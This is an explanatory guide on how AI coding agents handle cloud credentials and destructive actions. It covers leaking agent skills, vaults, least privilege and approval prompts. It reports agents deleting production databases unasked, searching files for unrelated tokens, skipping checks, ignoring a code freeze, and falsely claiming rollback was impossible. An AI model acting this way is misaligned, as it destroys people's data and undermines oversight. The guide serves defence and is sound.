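An agent trying to explain an unexpected plan has good reason to open the state file, which brings the password tulip-4471 into its context window even though it is marked as sensitive. If the configuration offers the password as an output, a value that other programs can request, `terraform output` hides it in the normal list but prints it in full in JSON format, which agents often request because it is easier to process. A saved plan file can also contain the password, so a pipeline that stores the plan for a person to approve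 has to protect that file as carefully as the state file.

Shared storage keeps the state file off the laptop and usually encrypts it on disk. But Terraform must read the state to produce a plan, so people and agents that run plans themselves can generally read the password. Newer versions of Terraform have write-only settings for some resources, which pass a value to the cloud provider without recording it in the plan or the state. Whoever writes the configuration has to choose these settings, and an agent that copies an older database entry will probably copy the older method.

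### Credentials in agent skills

A developer who wants an agent to handle databases can install a skill someone else wrote. The skill's scripts run on the developer's machine and can generally read the same files and environment variables as the agent. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a random tenth of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, a large marketplace, as of February 12, 2026.

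The researchers narrowed down the 17,022 skills, first using a keyword search to exclude 8,343 that showed no sign of handling credentials. For the rest, one program searched the instructions for sentences about sending or storing credentials, and another checked whether the code passed a credential to a log, a file or a network request. The researchers ran the remaining 3,156 skills with Claude Code in a sandbox containing fake credentials, each marked so that they could trace it. They ran every skill three times on an ordinary task and three times with a malicious instruction hidden in the material it processed. Three researchers then reviewed the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously. They concluded that 520 skills, or 3.1% of the original sample, leaked credentials. The leaks were malicious in 83 of these skills and careless in the other 437.

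| How careless skills exposed credentials | Issues | Skills affected |
|---|---|---|
| Printed them in logs, debug output or responses | 1,007 | 352 |
| Had them written into code, documentation or settings | 249 | 107 |
| Passed them insecurely, for example in a command or web address | 110 | 77 |
| Left them in temporary files, caches or command history | 5 | 5 |

Printing credentials accounts for 73.5% of the issues in carelessly written skills, and 59% of all 1,708 issues including those in malicious skills. Someone writing a script for personal use may print a token to check that it has arrived, and nobody else sees it. When an agent runs the same script, the token ends up in the agent's context window. One Google Workspace skill printed both the user's account token and the token used to renew it.

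Ordinary secret scanners cannot catch this because they search files for text that looks like a key. The published script contains only a command to print a variable, and the variable is empty until a user runs the script with their own credentials. For 76.3% of the affected skills, the researchers had to consider the instructions and the code together. For example, the code may forward whatever it receives to a web address, and only the instructions show that the agent will give it the user's password.

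The 3.1% includes skills that leaked mainly under attack. Of the careless skills, 237 leaked in at most one of the three ordinary runs and qualified because they leaked a credential when the hidden instruction was present. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that 89.6% of the affected skills leak during normal execution. The other 200 careless skills, about 1.2% of the sample, leaked in at least two of the three ordinary runs. The test also counts a password as leaked if it reached only the agent's own context, which is much less serious than a password exposed on a public website.

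Chen and colleagues report that 72% of the cases with credentials written into the skill showed signs of AI assistance, such as a mention of Claude or Copilot in the commit messages. They take this to suggest that coding assistants spread bad habits. But they give no figure for skills without such credentials, where the share could be just as high, because people who write skills for agents presumably use agents for much of their other work.

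### Leaks on public GitHub

GitGuardian's annual report gives the largest count of exposed credentials. In 2025 the company found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits, 34% more than the year before, according to The Hacker News' *The Credential Layer Is Expanding Faster Than Security Teams Can See It* (2026). The total covers code by both people and agents, and it would rise with the amount of code on GitHub even if everyone were as careful as before. GitGuardian also found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files, according to Stocks in *29 Million Secrets Leaked on GitHub Last Year*. That is less than 0.1% of the year's total, though MCP was only a year old when 2025 ended.

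GitGuardian also found that commits made with AI assistance leaked secrets at about twice the rate of commits made by people alone. The company sells secret scanning, so it has an interest in alarming figures, but it also has an unusually broad view of public GitHub, and the difference is large.

The comparison cannot establish that the assistants cause the difference, because developers chose for themselves whether to use one. OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026), an incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, nevertheless states that the tools "doubled the rate of secret leaks". Developers who chose to use an assistant may have less experience, and may have leaked more secrets even before they had one. Their projects may connect to more outside services and so have more keys to leak. If their commits are longer, each one also has more room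 for a mistake. However, AI-written commits without a label probably count as human work, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

A study could separate these explanations by measuring leaks per line of code for the same developers before and after they adopted an agent. The tool's part in the leak is already clear for the passwords in Claude Code's settings files, because Claude Code made a lasting copy of a command the developer had typed or approved once.

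## Choosing which credentials the agent gets

An agent cannot print, save or commit a password it never received. Before work on the checkout database starts, the developer can decide whether the agent needs a credential and, if so, what the credential permits and how long it lasts. Many developers skip this decision, so the agent uses whatever login is on the laptop. According to AWS, that login is often an administrator's role, a shared development role or even a production role.

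AWS advises customers to assume that an agent may use every permission it has, whatever its task. Companies give administrators permission to delete any stored file because a person will usually recognise the production files and leave them alone. An agent may not recognise them, and it can send thousands of requests in seconds.

### Whether it needs one

For the test database, the safest arrangement is to let the agent only open a pull request, since the pipeline then runs the plan with its own credentials. An agent that runs plans itself needs read access to the cloud account and the state file, which may contain passwords. Using the pipeline is slower, because the agent has to wait for it after each failed plan.

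*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential it was never issued, however capable it becomes. This is true only if the agent cannot reach any other credentials, and the PocketOS agent found one in an unrelated file. An agent should therefore run in a container or under a separate user account, where it cannot access the developer's saved logins.

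The same paper concludes that a program can work out the right permissions from the text of each task, something companies never managed to do for their human staff. But *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that the text can be ambiguous. If the task is "add a test database", the program must infer whether "test" means staging, and a wrong inference would give the agent access to production.

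### Its own identity or the user's

If the agent has to act in the cloud, it should have its own role, a named set of permissions that a program takes on temporarily. The role can have fewer permissions than the developer's, and the cloud provider's logs show which actions were the agent's. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online logins, which argues that agents should stop acting as if they were the user. Google Cloud already offers separate identities for agents and ties each one to the environment the agent runs in.

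A developer who uses Claude Code with an MCP server can specify which role the agent uses in the connection settings. Since developers may not do this, AWS suggests that the security team also attach a permission boundary to the role. The boundary limits what the role can do, even if someone later adds more permissions.

AWS also runs MCP servers that mark every request passing through them. A company can use the mark to let a developer delete files while refusing the same deletion from the developer's agent. But AWS acknowledges that if the agent runs the delete command in a shell, the request isn't marked and the deletion goes through. Limits on the role itself apply whether the agent uses the MCP server or a shell.

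### Read or write, staging or everything

An agent that investigates a fault or a high bill usually needs only read access. An agent doing the checkout task needs permission to create a database in the staging account, but not to delete one or change a firewall rule. With only that permission, the agent in the earlier hypothetical case could not have built the database in production or opened it to the internet.

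If DataTalks.Club had put its new website in a separate AWS account and confined the agent's role to that account, the agent could not have deleted the course platform, even with the wrong state file. Separate read and write credentials would not have prevented the deletion, because the agent needed permission to delete the duplicates.

An agent given a broad role may not use it sparingly. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* with 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools that could complete it, three of which had more power than necessary. Six of the eleven models used a powerful tool in more than 30% of tasks before trying all the ordinary ones. Rates were among the highest for infrastructure tasks, ranging from 7.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.3% for the small model Qwen3-8B. Models were more likely to use a powerful tool after temporary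 errors. GPT-5.2 chose one first in only 5 tasks, but switched to one in another 35 after trying two ordinary tools.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) repeated the tasks with a label on each tool that rated its power from 1 to 10 (*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*). The labels reduced early use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, but most models still used them once every ordinary tool had failed. Adding an instruction to use the least power necessary helped more, in the best case raising the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. Newer models may do better, but these results are too weak to justify giving an agent permissions it should never use.

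Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access its task needs. Few organisations achieve it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more access than they needed. One reason is that people widen a role whenever a request fails and never narrow it afterwards, a habit that AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* warns against. AWS has a tool that drafts a narrower role from the log of what the agent has used. Someone still has to read the draft, because if the agent habitually chose overpowered tools, the new role would permit them.

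### Minutes or months

A traditional AWS access key works until someone disables it. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* reports that in August 2026 the company, which sells secret scanning, rechecked 10,616 keys that had leaked publicly over the previous four years and found that 88% still worked. Among the 2,903 working keys whose age it could determine, the median age was five years. Most gave access to accounts that cost their owners almost nothing and were probably abandoned experiments, but 768 gave full control of a company's account.

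The alternative is a temporary credential that expires automatically. AWS recommends a lifetime of 15 to 60 minutes for agents. A credential that expires during a long apply can leave the change half finished, so the shortest setting is not always best. A short lifetime also doesn't prevent the agent's own mistakes, because the agent can delete a database with one request.

### How a broker keeps the key from the model

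Many teams store credentials in a vault, a service that encrypts them and controls who can fetch them. If the agent fetches the password itself, the password still ends up in its context window. To prevent that, a separate program called a broker has to use the credential on the agent's behalf:

1. An administrator stores a key in the vault and links it to one service, such as GitHub.
2. The agent receives only the name of the connection.
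3. When the agent needs something from GitHub, it sends the broker a request that contains no key.
4. The broker checks the destination, adds the key and forwards the request.
5. GitHub's answer comes back to the agent through the broker.

*Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for AI in healthcare, places such a broker in its own container beside each agent. The broker can also limit the number and size of the agent's requests. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) extends the idea to remote servers, where the broker logs in and runs the command so that the agent never holds the login key. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes another system, in which the broker carries out only the exact operation the user has approved.

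### A test of one vault

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a vault of this kind on September 27 and describe the test in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. They work for Corvic AI, which makes the vault.

The researchers ran test code in the sandbox where Corvic's customers run agent-written code. The code had access to one connection at a time, first to FRED, an economic data service, and then to GitHub. They wrote down the expected result of each of the 16 checks in advance. Some checks searched for the key in environment variables, in the usual credential files and in the request as the code saw it. Others sent requests to websites that repeat back what they receive, to see whether the vault attached the key to requests for the wrong destination.

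All 16 checks gave the expected result. GitHub accepted a request as authenticated although the code that sent it held no key. None of the 20 environment variables contained a secret, and the key did not appear in any of the repeated requests. OpenAI's service, which was unrelated to either connection, refused a request because it carried no credentials. The sandbox could not reach the two internal addresses where programs on Amazon's and Google's clouds can get credentials.

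The FRED connection failed because Corvic's vault was set up to send the key in a request header, but FRED expects it in the web address. Kenney and colleagues treated this as a configuration error that leaked nothing and scored it separately. The failure also makes the FRED half of the test less convincing than the GitHub half, because without a successful login, not finding the key elsewhere is poor evidence that the vault was withholding it.

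The vendor's test was small and did not include an agent under attack or a service that redirects requests to another address. The vault works by adding headers to web requests, but most databases don't accept logins that way, so a database password like tulip-4471 would need a different kind of broker.

### What an agent can do without seeing the key

If the stored GitHub key can delete repositories, an agent can ask the broker to delete one, and the broker will add the key as usual. Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats before and after adding a vault, on a scale up to 25. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with too much access fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but the reasoning is sound, because moving a key into a vault doesn't change what the key permits.

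A broker can refuse some requests itself. It might allow the agent to read from a service but not delete anything, or limit the agent to one repository. Someone has to write those rules, which involves the same choices as designing a narrow role.

### A proposal for keys in hardware

Ordinary keys work for anyone who copies them. In November 2026 an independent researcher proposed replacing them with keys that cannot leave a security chip. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, starts from five incidents and finds four kinds of failure:

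- **Exposed keys.** The agent and any other program on the machine can read the credentials and use them from anywhere.
- **Safeguards inside the agent.** Text that misleads the agent can also switch off its protections.
- **Too much access.** Credentials permit far more than the task requires and last too long.
- **No attribution.** A service cannot tell the agent's actions from the user's, or find out who authorised them.

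The design borrows from passkeys, which are login keys stored on phones and laptops, each for a single website. The authenticator, a program separate from the agent, creates a different key in the security chip for each service. The user then signs a mandate that states which services the agent may use, which actions it may take, when the permission ends and which actions need fresh approval.

Before the agent acts, the authenticator checks the request against the mandate. The program that runs the agent reads the service's address from the live network connection and passes it to the authenticator, so the model cannot supply a false one. For a high-risk action, the authenticator sends a summary to the user's phone and waits for approval. It then signs the request with the key, and the service issues a short-lived token that is useless without that key. The authenticator also keeps a signed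 record of every request it allows or refuses.

Ganesan expects that the design would have blocked three of the five incidents and limited the other two. All five involved attackers. For an agent that makes a mistake, the mandate would probably matter more than the chip, because hardware cannot check whether the agent has understood its task. Ganesan also concedes that most desktop systems cannot prove which program requested a signature, and that people may approve requests without reading them.

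Nobody has built the full system, and it would work only with services that accept it. The brokers are further along. Corvic's vault is in commercial use, and *CapSeal* describes a working prototype and a plan for evaluating it. Any AWS customer can already use roles, permission boundaries and temporary credentials.

### Passwords that Terraform does not keep

Terraform's write-only arguments, which require version 1.11 or later, keep a password out of the state file and saved plans. HashiCorp's *Manage sensitive data in your configuration* pairs them with ephemeral values, available since version 1.10. Terraform does not store these values either, and they exist only while it is running.

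For the checkout database, Terraform could generate a random password as an ephemeral value and save it in AWS Secrets Manager, Amazon's vault, because Terraform discards its own copy. It would then read the password back and pass it to the database through the write-only argument `password_wo`. Terraform can't detect when the password changes, so the developer raises a version number in the configuration to make Terraform set a new password.

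Setting a database password through `password_wo` protects it from an agent that opens the state file to explain a plan. It does not help if the agent writes the password directly into the configuration. HashiCorp's *Use write-only arguments* shows that Terraform accepts this, and the password is then stored in the repository. An agent whose role can read the vault can also still print the password. Older copies of the state file still contain the previous password, so a team that switches an existing database to `password_wo` should change the password at the same time.

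### Two credentials in the same log

Suppose an agent investigating a failed connection to checkout-test, the staging database, prints its login details to a pipeline log that the whole team can read. Those details could be an administrator's permanent AWS key or a database token that the agent had just created. AWS's *IAM database authentication* describes these tokens, which replace the password and expire after 15 minutes.

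| | Administrator key | Database token |
|---|---|---|
| A reader of the log at 14:10 | Can read, change or delete almost anything in the account, including production, and create new users | Can log in to checkout-test, if the network allows it, with the rights of that database user |
| A reader at 14:20 | Can do the same | Cannot log in, but a connection opened before 14:15 stays open |
| A reader six months later | Can do the same, unless someone has disabled the key | Can do nothing with it |
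| Record of use | AWS's activity log, CloudTrail, covers most changes to the account | CloudTrail does not record the login, so the team needs the database's own logs |
| Work for the team | Disable and replace the key, then search the whole account for changes | Close open connections and check one database |

The token is far safer, but only if the agent printed nothing else and the staging database contains only test data. The agent needs temporary AWS credentials to create the token. If it printed every environment variable, those credentials could be in the log too, and a reader could use them to make new tokens until the credentials expired. If someone has filled the staging database with a copy of the customer records, 15 minutes is long enough to download them.

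### After a leak

If the agent commits the password tulip-4471 to the team's repository, the password remains in Git's history and in every colleague's copy of the repository even after the line is deleted. GitHub's *Secret leakage risks* recommends also revoking and replacing the credential.

The first step is to revoke the exposed credential. For a database password, that means changing it at the database and closing any open connections. For an AWS key, Kruse, in *What to Do If You Inadvertently Expose an AWS Access Key*, recommends disabling it before deleting it, so that the team can turn it back on if an important program stops working. Anyone who had the key may have used it to create temporary credentials, some of which last up to 36 hours after the key has changed. The team can block those with a rule that rejects every temporary credential issued before a given time. Kruse says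 the team can set up a replacement before disabling the key only if the key just reads data that was meant to be public.

AWS looks for leaked keys and restricts those it finds, but it leaves them working to avoid interrupting the customer's systems, so the owner has to disable them. Truffle Security found these restrictions on 929 of the 7,590 working keys that belonged to individual users. Of those 929, 112 had a version of the restriction that AWS stopped applying in 2023.

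Next, the team issues a replacement credential, ideally with less access and a shorter lifetime than the old one. Nobody should paste it into the agent's chat to restart the work.

The third step is to find out whether anyone used the credential. The search should start from the moment of the leak, which may be months before anyone noticed it. The team should look for missing or altered data, and also for new users and keys, which an intruder could use to return after the original key stops working.

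Last, the team can delete the pipeline log, the agent's transcripts and any memory file that contains the password. Git's history is harder to clean. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* explains that rewriting the history leaves the password in other people's copies, in forks and in old pull requests. A colleague with an old copy can also put the password back with an ordinary pull and push. GitHub advises that rewriting the history may not be worth the trouble once the password no longer works.

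## Deciding which actions need approval

A narrow role limits the damage an agent can do, but it still has to permit some actions that are harmless in one situation and disastrous in another. An agent with permission to delete its own failed test databases can often also delete one that a colleague is using. Someone has to decide what the agent may do alone, what needs a person's approval, and what it should be unable to do.

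### How agents come to act without approval

An unapproved action often begins when a command fails and the model proposes another way to finish the task. If the agent's access happens to allow it, the new command succeeds and the work continues.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's log of its own agents' misbehaviour. One agent met a login error and began searching environment variables and settings files for other access tokens. Another failed a pre-deployment check and tried again with an option that skips it. One uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to run migrations on a production database. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds a case in which someone asked for read-only access to billing and the agent chose a role with full control of the account. An automated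 check blocked the action.

Anthropic distinguishes overeager actions from honest mistakes. An overeager agent understands the goal but does more than the user would approve. An agent that makes an honest mistake is wrong about what its action will affect. For example, when a user said "cancel my job", the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although it could have been someone else's.

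An instruction to ask before acting may restrain an overeager agent, but it does little to prevent honest mistakes, because an agent that misidentifies a production disk as a staging disk has no reason to ask.

### Prompt rules and enforced limits

A model may or may not follow a prompt instruction such as "Never delete anything in production." If the agent's role has no permission to delete production resources, the cloud provider enforces the rule by refusing the request, whatever the agent's reasoning. A team can check whether it is enforced by asking whether the deletion would go through if the agent ignored the rule.

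Permission prompts in the agent program fall in between. The program shows them regardless of what the model intends, but users can switch them off, and a script the user has approved can take actions the prompt didn't show.

### PocketOS: nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The company lost its production database on Friday, April 24, 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Cursor*. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane.

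An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging when it found that two credentials didn't match. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume (a storage disk) at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove website domains, without knowing that it could also delete volumes.

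The agent sent a single delete request, and Railway's API carried it out without requiring confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the volume that held both the production database and Railway's backups. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars and found no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the rental companies rebuild those records from payment histories, calendars and emails.

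When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, without checking the volume's identifier or reading Railway's documentation. Such explanations can be wrong, but this one fits the sequence of events. In Anthropic's terms, the agent was overeager, because nobody had asked it to delete anything, and mistaken about what it was deleting.

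The agent also quoted a rule from its prompt against running destructive git commands unless the user requested them. As quoted, the rule covers git but not cloud storage, so an agent could follow it exactly and still delete the volume. The agent also quoted a blunter rule against guessing, which it had plainly broken.

Reports differ on whether the data survived. When Crane wrote, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover anything. By April 27 Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, helped restore it within an hour. That hour must have started when Cooper stepped in, not at the deletion.

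*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's reply by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, explains why the backups seemed to be lost. The delete request also removed them from the customer's view, but Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site. Crane was therefore right that PocketOS had no recent backup it could access, although a recent copy existed.

Crane also writes that every Railway token had full power. Abdelwahab disagrees, saying that narrower tokens existed, some limited to one project or environment, but admits that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Most of the types Abdelwahab lists limit where a token works, not what it can do there, so a token that could only manage domains may not have been available.

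Railway has since changed its API so that a deletion takes effect only after 48 hours, as deletions on its website already did. It also delays the deletion of backups. Crane accused Cursor of advertising safeguards that did not stop destructive commands, and pointed to a bug, acknowledged by a Cursor employee in December 2025, in which the agent ran more commands after a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it had found no statement on the incident from Cursor or Anthropic.

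### Replit: a freeze that existed only in the chat

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs whole applications from a conversation. After nine days the agent deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies, according to SaaStr.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system. The agent ran database queries that returned no results, then issued destructive commands. Fortune (2025) reported that, when asked about it later, the agent responded that it had "panicked" and ignored an order not to proceed without approval.

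SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters during the project. None of them could enforce the freeze, because Replit had no way to stop the agent from making changes while the conversation continued. The development version of the app also shared a database with the live version, which Lemkin had not realised. Even a command that looked like part of the testing could therefore destroy real records.

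The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns the database to an earlier state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version. Lemkin tried it anyway. "The rollback did work," Lemkin wrote on July 18, in a post that LatestLY reproduces.

SaaStr describes the agent's false statement as a lie and an attempt at concealment. But by SaaStr's own account, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it may simply have invented an answer. The danger to the user is the same in either case. Lemkin told Fortune that with more experience of such tools, "I would have challenged that".

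Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. He promised a refund and an investigation, according to CPO Magazine. Within days, Replit began testing separate databases for development and production. All users were expected to get them within weeks, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*.

Replit's current documentation says that the platform blocks its agent from modifying the production database and lets it read live data only from a read-only copy. The agent can still change the structure of the development database, and those changes reach production when the user publishes the app. Before applying them, Replit flags any that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. Users still need to check carefully before approving, because Replit drops the data in a renamed column unless the user confirms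 that it was renamed.

### Kiro and the 13-hour AWS outage

In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused an outage at AWS two months earlier. Amazon published a sharp rebuttal the next day. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* and GeekWire give both accounts.

| | *Financial Times* and its sources | Amazon |
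|---|---|---|
| Cause | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | A misconfigured role gave an engineer broader permissions than expected |
| Part played by AI | The agent worked without human intervention | A coincidence, since any tool or manual action could have had the same result |
| Approval | No second person had to approve the change, though AWS normally requires this | Kiro asks for authorisation by default |
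| Extent | 13 hours | One cost-tracking service in one region, with no customer inquiries |
| Other incidents | A second outage involved Amazon Q Developer, another AI tool | The second event happened elsewhere in Amazon, not in AWS |

The two accounts are mostly compatible. Amazon disputes the cause, but in its statement it does not describe what Kiro did or deny that Kiro deleted the environment. The outage was small for a company of Amazon's size because it affected a region in mainland China and a service, AWS Cost Explorer, that only shows customers what they are spending.

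Kiro asks for approval by default, so either someone had changed that setting or someone approved the deletion that caused the outage. Amazon has not said which. It responded by requiring a colleague's review for production access, so it evidently saw a problem with its approval process as well as with one role's permissions.

A similar argument followed in March 2026, after outages in Amazon's retail business. Fortune, citing CNBC, reported that internal documents had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors behind a series of incidents, but that someone removed the reference before the meeting about them. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that its systems had let a human error spread further than it should have.

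### Who was to blame?

After each of these incidents, people disagreed over whether to blame the model, its permissions, or the platform it worked on. One way to test each view is to ask whether changing only the blamed part would have prevented the loss.

Gizmodo faults the model in its reply to Amazon, arguing that a person could have made the same error but an agent did. This holds for PocketOS and Replit, where nobody had asked for a deletion, and for Kiro if the *Financial Times* sources are right. Crane says PocketOS was using Anthropic's best model at the time, so the vendor could not reply that PocketOS should have bought a better one. Models have improved since and may choose deletion less often. But the model's poor judgement doesn't explain why a single request could erase a company's records, or why test commands reached live data.

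Amazon blames overly broad permissions, and its own case best supports that explanation, because Kiro could not have deleted the environment with a narrower role. But "user error" is a strange name for the incident, because Amazon employed the engineer, ran the approval process and made the agent.

The same argument is weaker for the other two cases. Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the PocketOS loss partly to a decision to give the agent access to production. By Crane's account, nobody made that decision, because the agent found the token itself. Crane did make a mistake by leaving a powerful token in a readable file, but Railway's design made that mistake easy. According to heise online, Lemkin later advised users to be certain which data an agent can access. That is good advice, but at the time Replit gave its users one database for everything, so they could follow it only by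 keeping real data out of the app.

Crane mostly blames the platform, and the repairs support that view. Separate databases would have saved Lemkin's records whatever the agent did, and a 48-hour delay would have let Crane undo the deletion. Railway has a fair defence, since its API had always carried out any valid request and its customers' scripts relied on that. But an API designed for scripts was a poor fit for agents, and Railway was better placed to know this than a small company that rents out software.

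In these cases, the models made bad decisions, and the platforms and permissions allowed those decisions to cause outages. Teams trying to prevent another outage will find it more useful to focus on the platforms and permissions, because they can change a permission immediately but cannot retrain a model.

### How to sort actions

A team can sort an agent's possible actions in five steps:

1. **Find the worst target.** Consider everything the agent's credentials can reach, not just what the task concerns. The PocketOS agent believed it was working in staging.
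2. **Check whether someone can undo the action.** If that depends on a backup, count the action as permanent until someone has restored from that backup successfully.
3. **Ask who would feel it.** The effects may stay in the agent's own workspace, or they may reach colleagues, customers or strangers.
4. **Estimate the cost.** This includes cloud charges, downtime and hours of repair work.
5. **Decide.** The agent can act freely if the action is easy to undo, affects only its own work and costs little. If any of these is untrue, a person should approve it. If the action could do permanent damage to customers, or would remove a safeguard, the agent should not have the permission at all.

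Anthropic used a similar idea to grade harmful actions in real sessions on a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file on one computer scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

For the checkout team, the result might look like this:

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Who or what it affects | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
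| Edit Terraform files on a separate branch | Yes, with git | The agent's own branch | Run freely |
| Create a small database in staging | Yes, by deleting it | Staging, at a cost of a few dollars | Run freely, up to a spending limit |
| Start 50 large servers in staging | Yes, but not the bill | The company's budget | Ask for approval |
| Delete a staging database | Only from a backup | Colleagues who are testing | Ask for approval |
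| Open a firewall port | Yes, but not any copying of data while it was open | Possibly anyone on the internet | Ask for approval |
| Apply a change to production | Depends on the change | Customers | Ask for approval |
| Delete the production database or its backups | Perhaps not | Every customer | Make impossible |
| Turn off logging or deletion protection, or widen the agent's own role | Yes, but not the harm done in the meantime | The whole account | Make impossible |

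The team should sort actions by their effects, because a command's name may not show everything it can do. In the loss that Antipov described, a command for comparing two database structures emptied a live database. The same command can also belong in different rows depending on where it runs. Restarting a service is trivial in staging, but in production it may interrupt customers' payments.

"Make impossible" applies only to the agent. A person may occasionally need to delete a production database, and can do so with a separate login that the agent cannot access.

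Approval also has to come through a channel the agent doesn't control. Crane suggests requiring the user to type the volume's name or confirm by text message or email. Typing the name would slow down a careless person, but an agent can type it too, so a message to the user's phone is a much better barrier.

### Approval fatigue

If an agent asks about every command, people stop reading the questions. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%.

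Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. An experiment that Anthropic published in August provides better evidence. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

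These testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with its own automated check, so it had a reason to publish figures that make people look bad. But even if developers at work caught three times as large a share of such commands, they would still miss more than half.

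Many users avoid approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. About half of active command-line users have written a standing rule that approves certain commands in advance, and these rules are often broad enough to allow almost anything.

People seem to pay more attention when they are asked to approve a whole piece of work. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its requests to run a single command. Some of those plans are surely rejected over taste rather than safety, but a user who rejects a plan has usually read at least some of it.

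This suggests that a program should ask for approval rarely and describe the consequences when it does. The PocketOS agent's request identified the volume only by a string that began "3d2c42fb". If Cursor had asked Crane to approve that command, the command would not have shown that the volume held the production database. A useful approval request would name the database and the environment, and state what would be deleted and how old the newest backup is. The program should get those facts from the cloud provider, not the agent, because an agent that is wrong about the environment will also describe it wrongly.

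Automated reviewers can take over much of the routine approval, but Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### Deletion protection

Even careful reviewers sometimes approve the wrong deletion, so the platform should make deletion difficult or slow. Amazon's managed databases have a setting called deletion protection, which makes AWS refuse any request to delete the database until someone turns the setting off. This stops an agent from accidentally deleting the wrong database, but an agent whose role allows it to change the setting could respond to the refusal by turning protection off and trying again.

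Terraform has a similar option, `prevent_destroy`, which makes it reject any plan that would destroy the resource. This protects against an error in a Terraform run, but not if the agent deletes the database with another tool or removes the database's whole entry, including the `prevent_destroy` line, from the configuration.

Another approach is to delay the deletion. Railway now waits 48 hours before it erases a volume, and Replit keeps a removed production database for seven days. The delay helps only if somebody notices in time, and 48 hours is too short if an agent deletes a volume on Friday afternoon and nobody looks until Monday. In May 2026 a Railway customer asked for help with a deleted project that held a client's orders and product images, and an employee answered that the project could not be recovered (*Need to restore a deleted project with production data*).

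Such a delay also covers only the deletion of a whole volume or database. If an agent empties the tables inside a database, the volume stays in place and the platform has no deletion to delay. In a Railway forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had lost data this way asked for the same recovery as PocketOS. The customer was told that the situations were very different, because the PocketOS agent had deleted the volume itself and Railway keeps a snapshot when a volume is deleted.

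### Separate backups and tested restores

A backup protects against an agent's mistake only if the agent cannot delete it. PocketOS kept its recent backups on the same volume as the data. At DataTalks.Club, AWS removed the automatic backups along with the database. Each company got its data back because its provider happened to hold another copy that the company could not access.

Other customers cannot count on that. In *Database Recovery*, persone950 asked Railway to restore a production database that someone had deleted by mistake. Railway replied automatically that it does not recover data lost through a user's own actions, and advised setting up backups for next time.

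It is safer to copy the database every day to a second cloud account that the agent cannot access, using a credential that can add backups but not delete them. With daily copies, PocketOS would have lost at most a day of bookings instead of facing a three-month gap.

Teams often discover that a backup is missing or unusable only when they need it. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that wiped a finished season from a production server. The show could not air, which suggests nobody had a usable copy.

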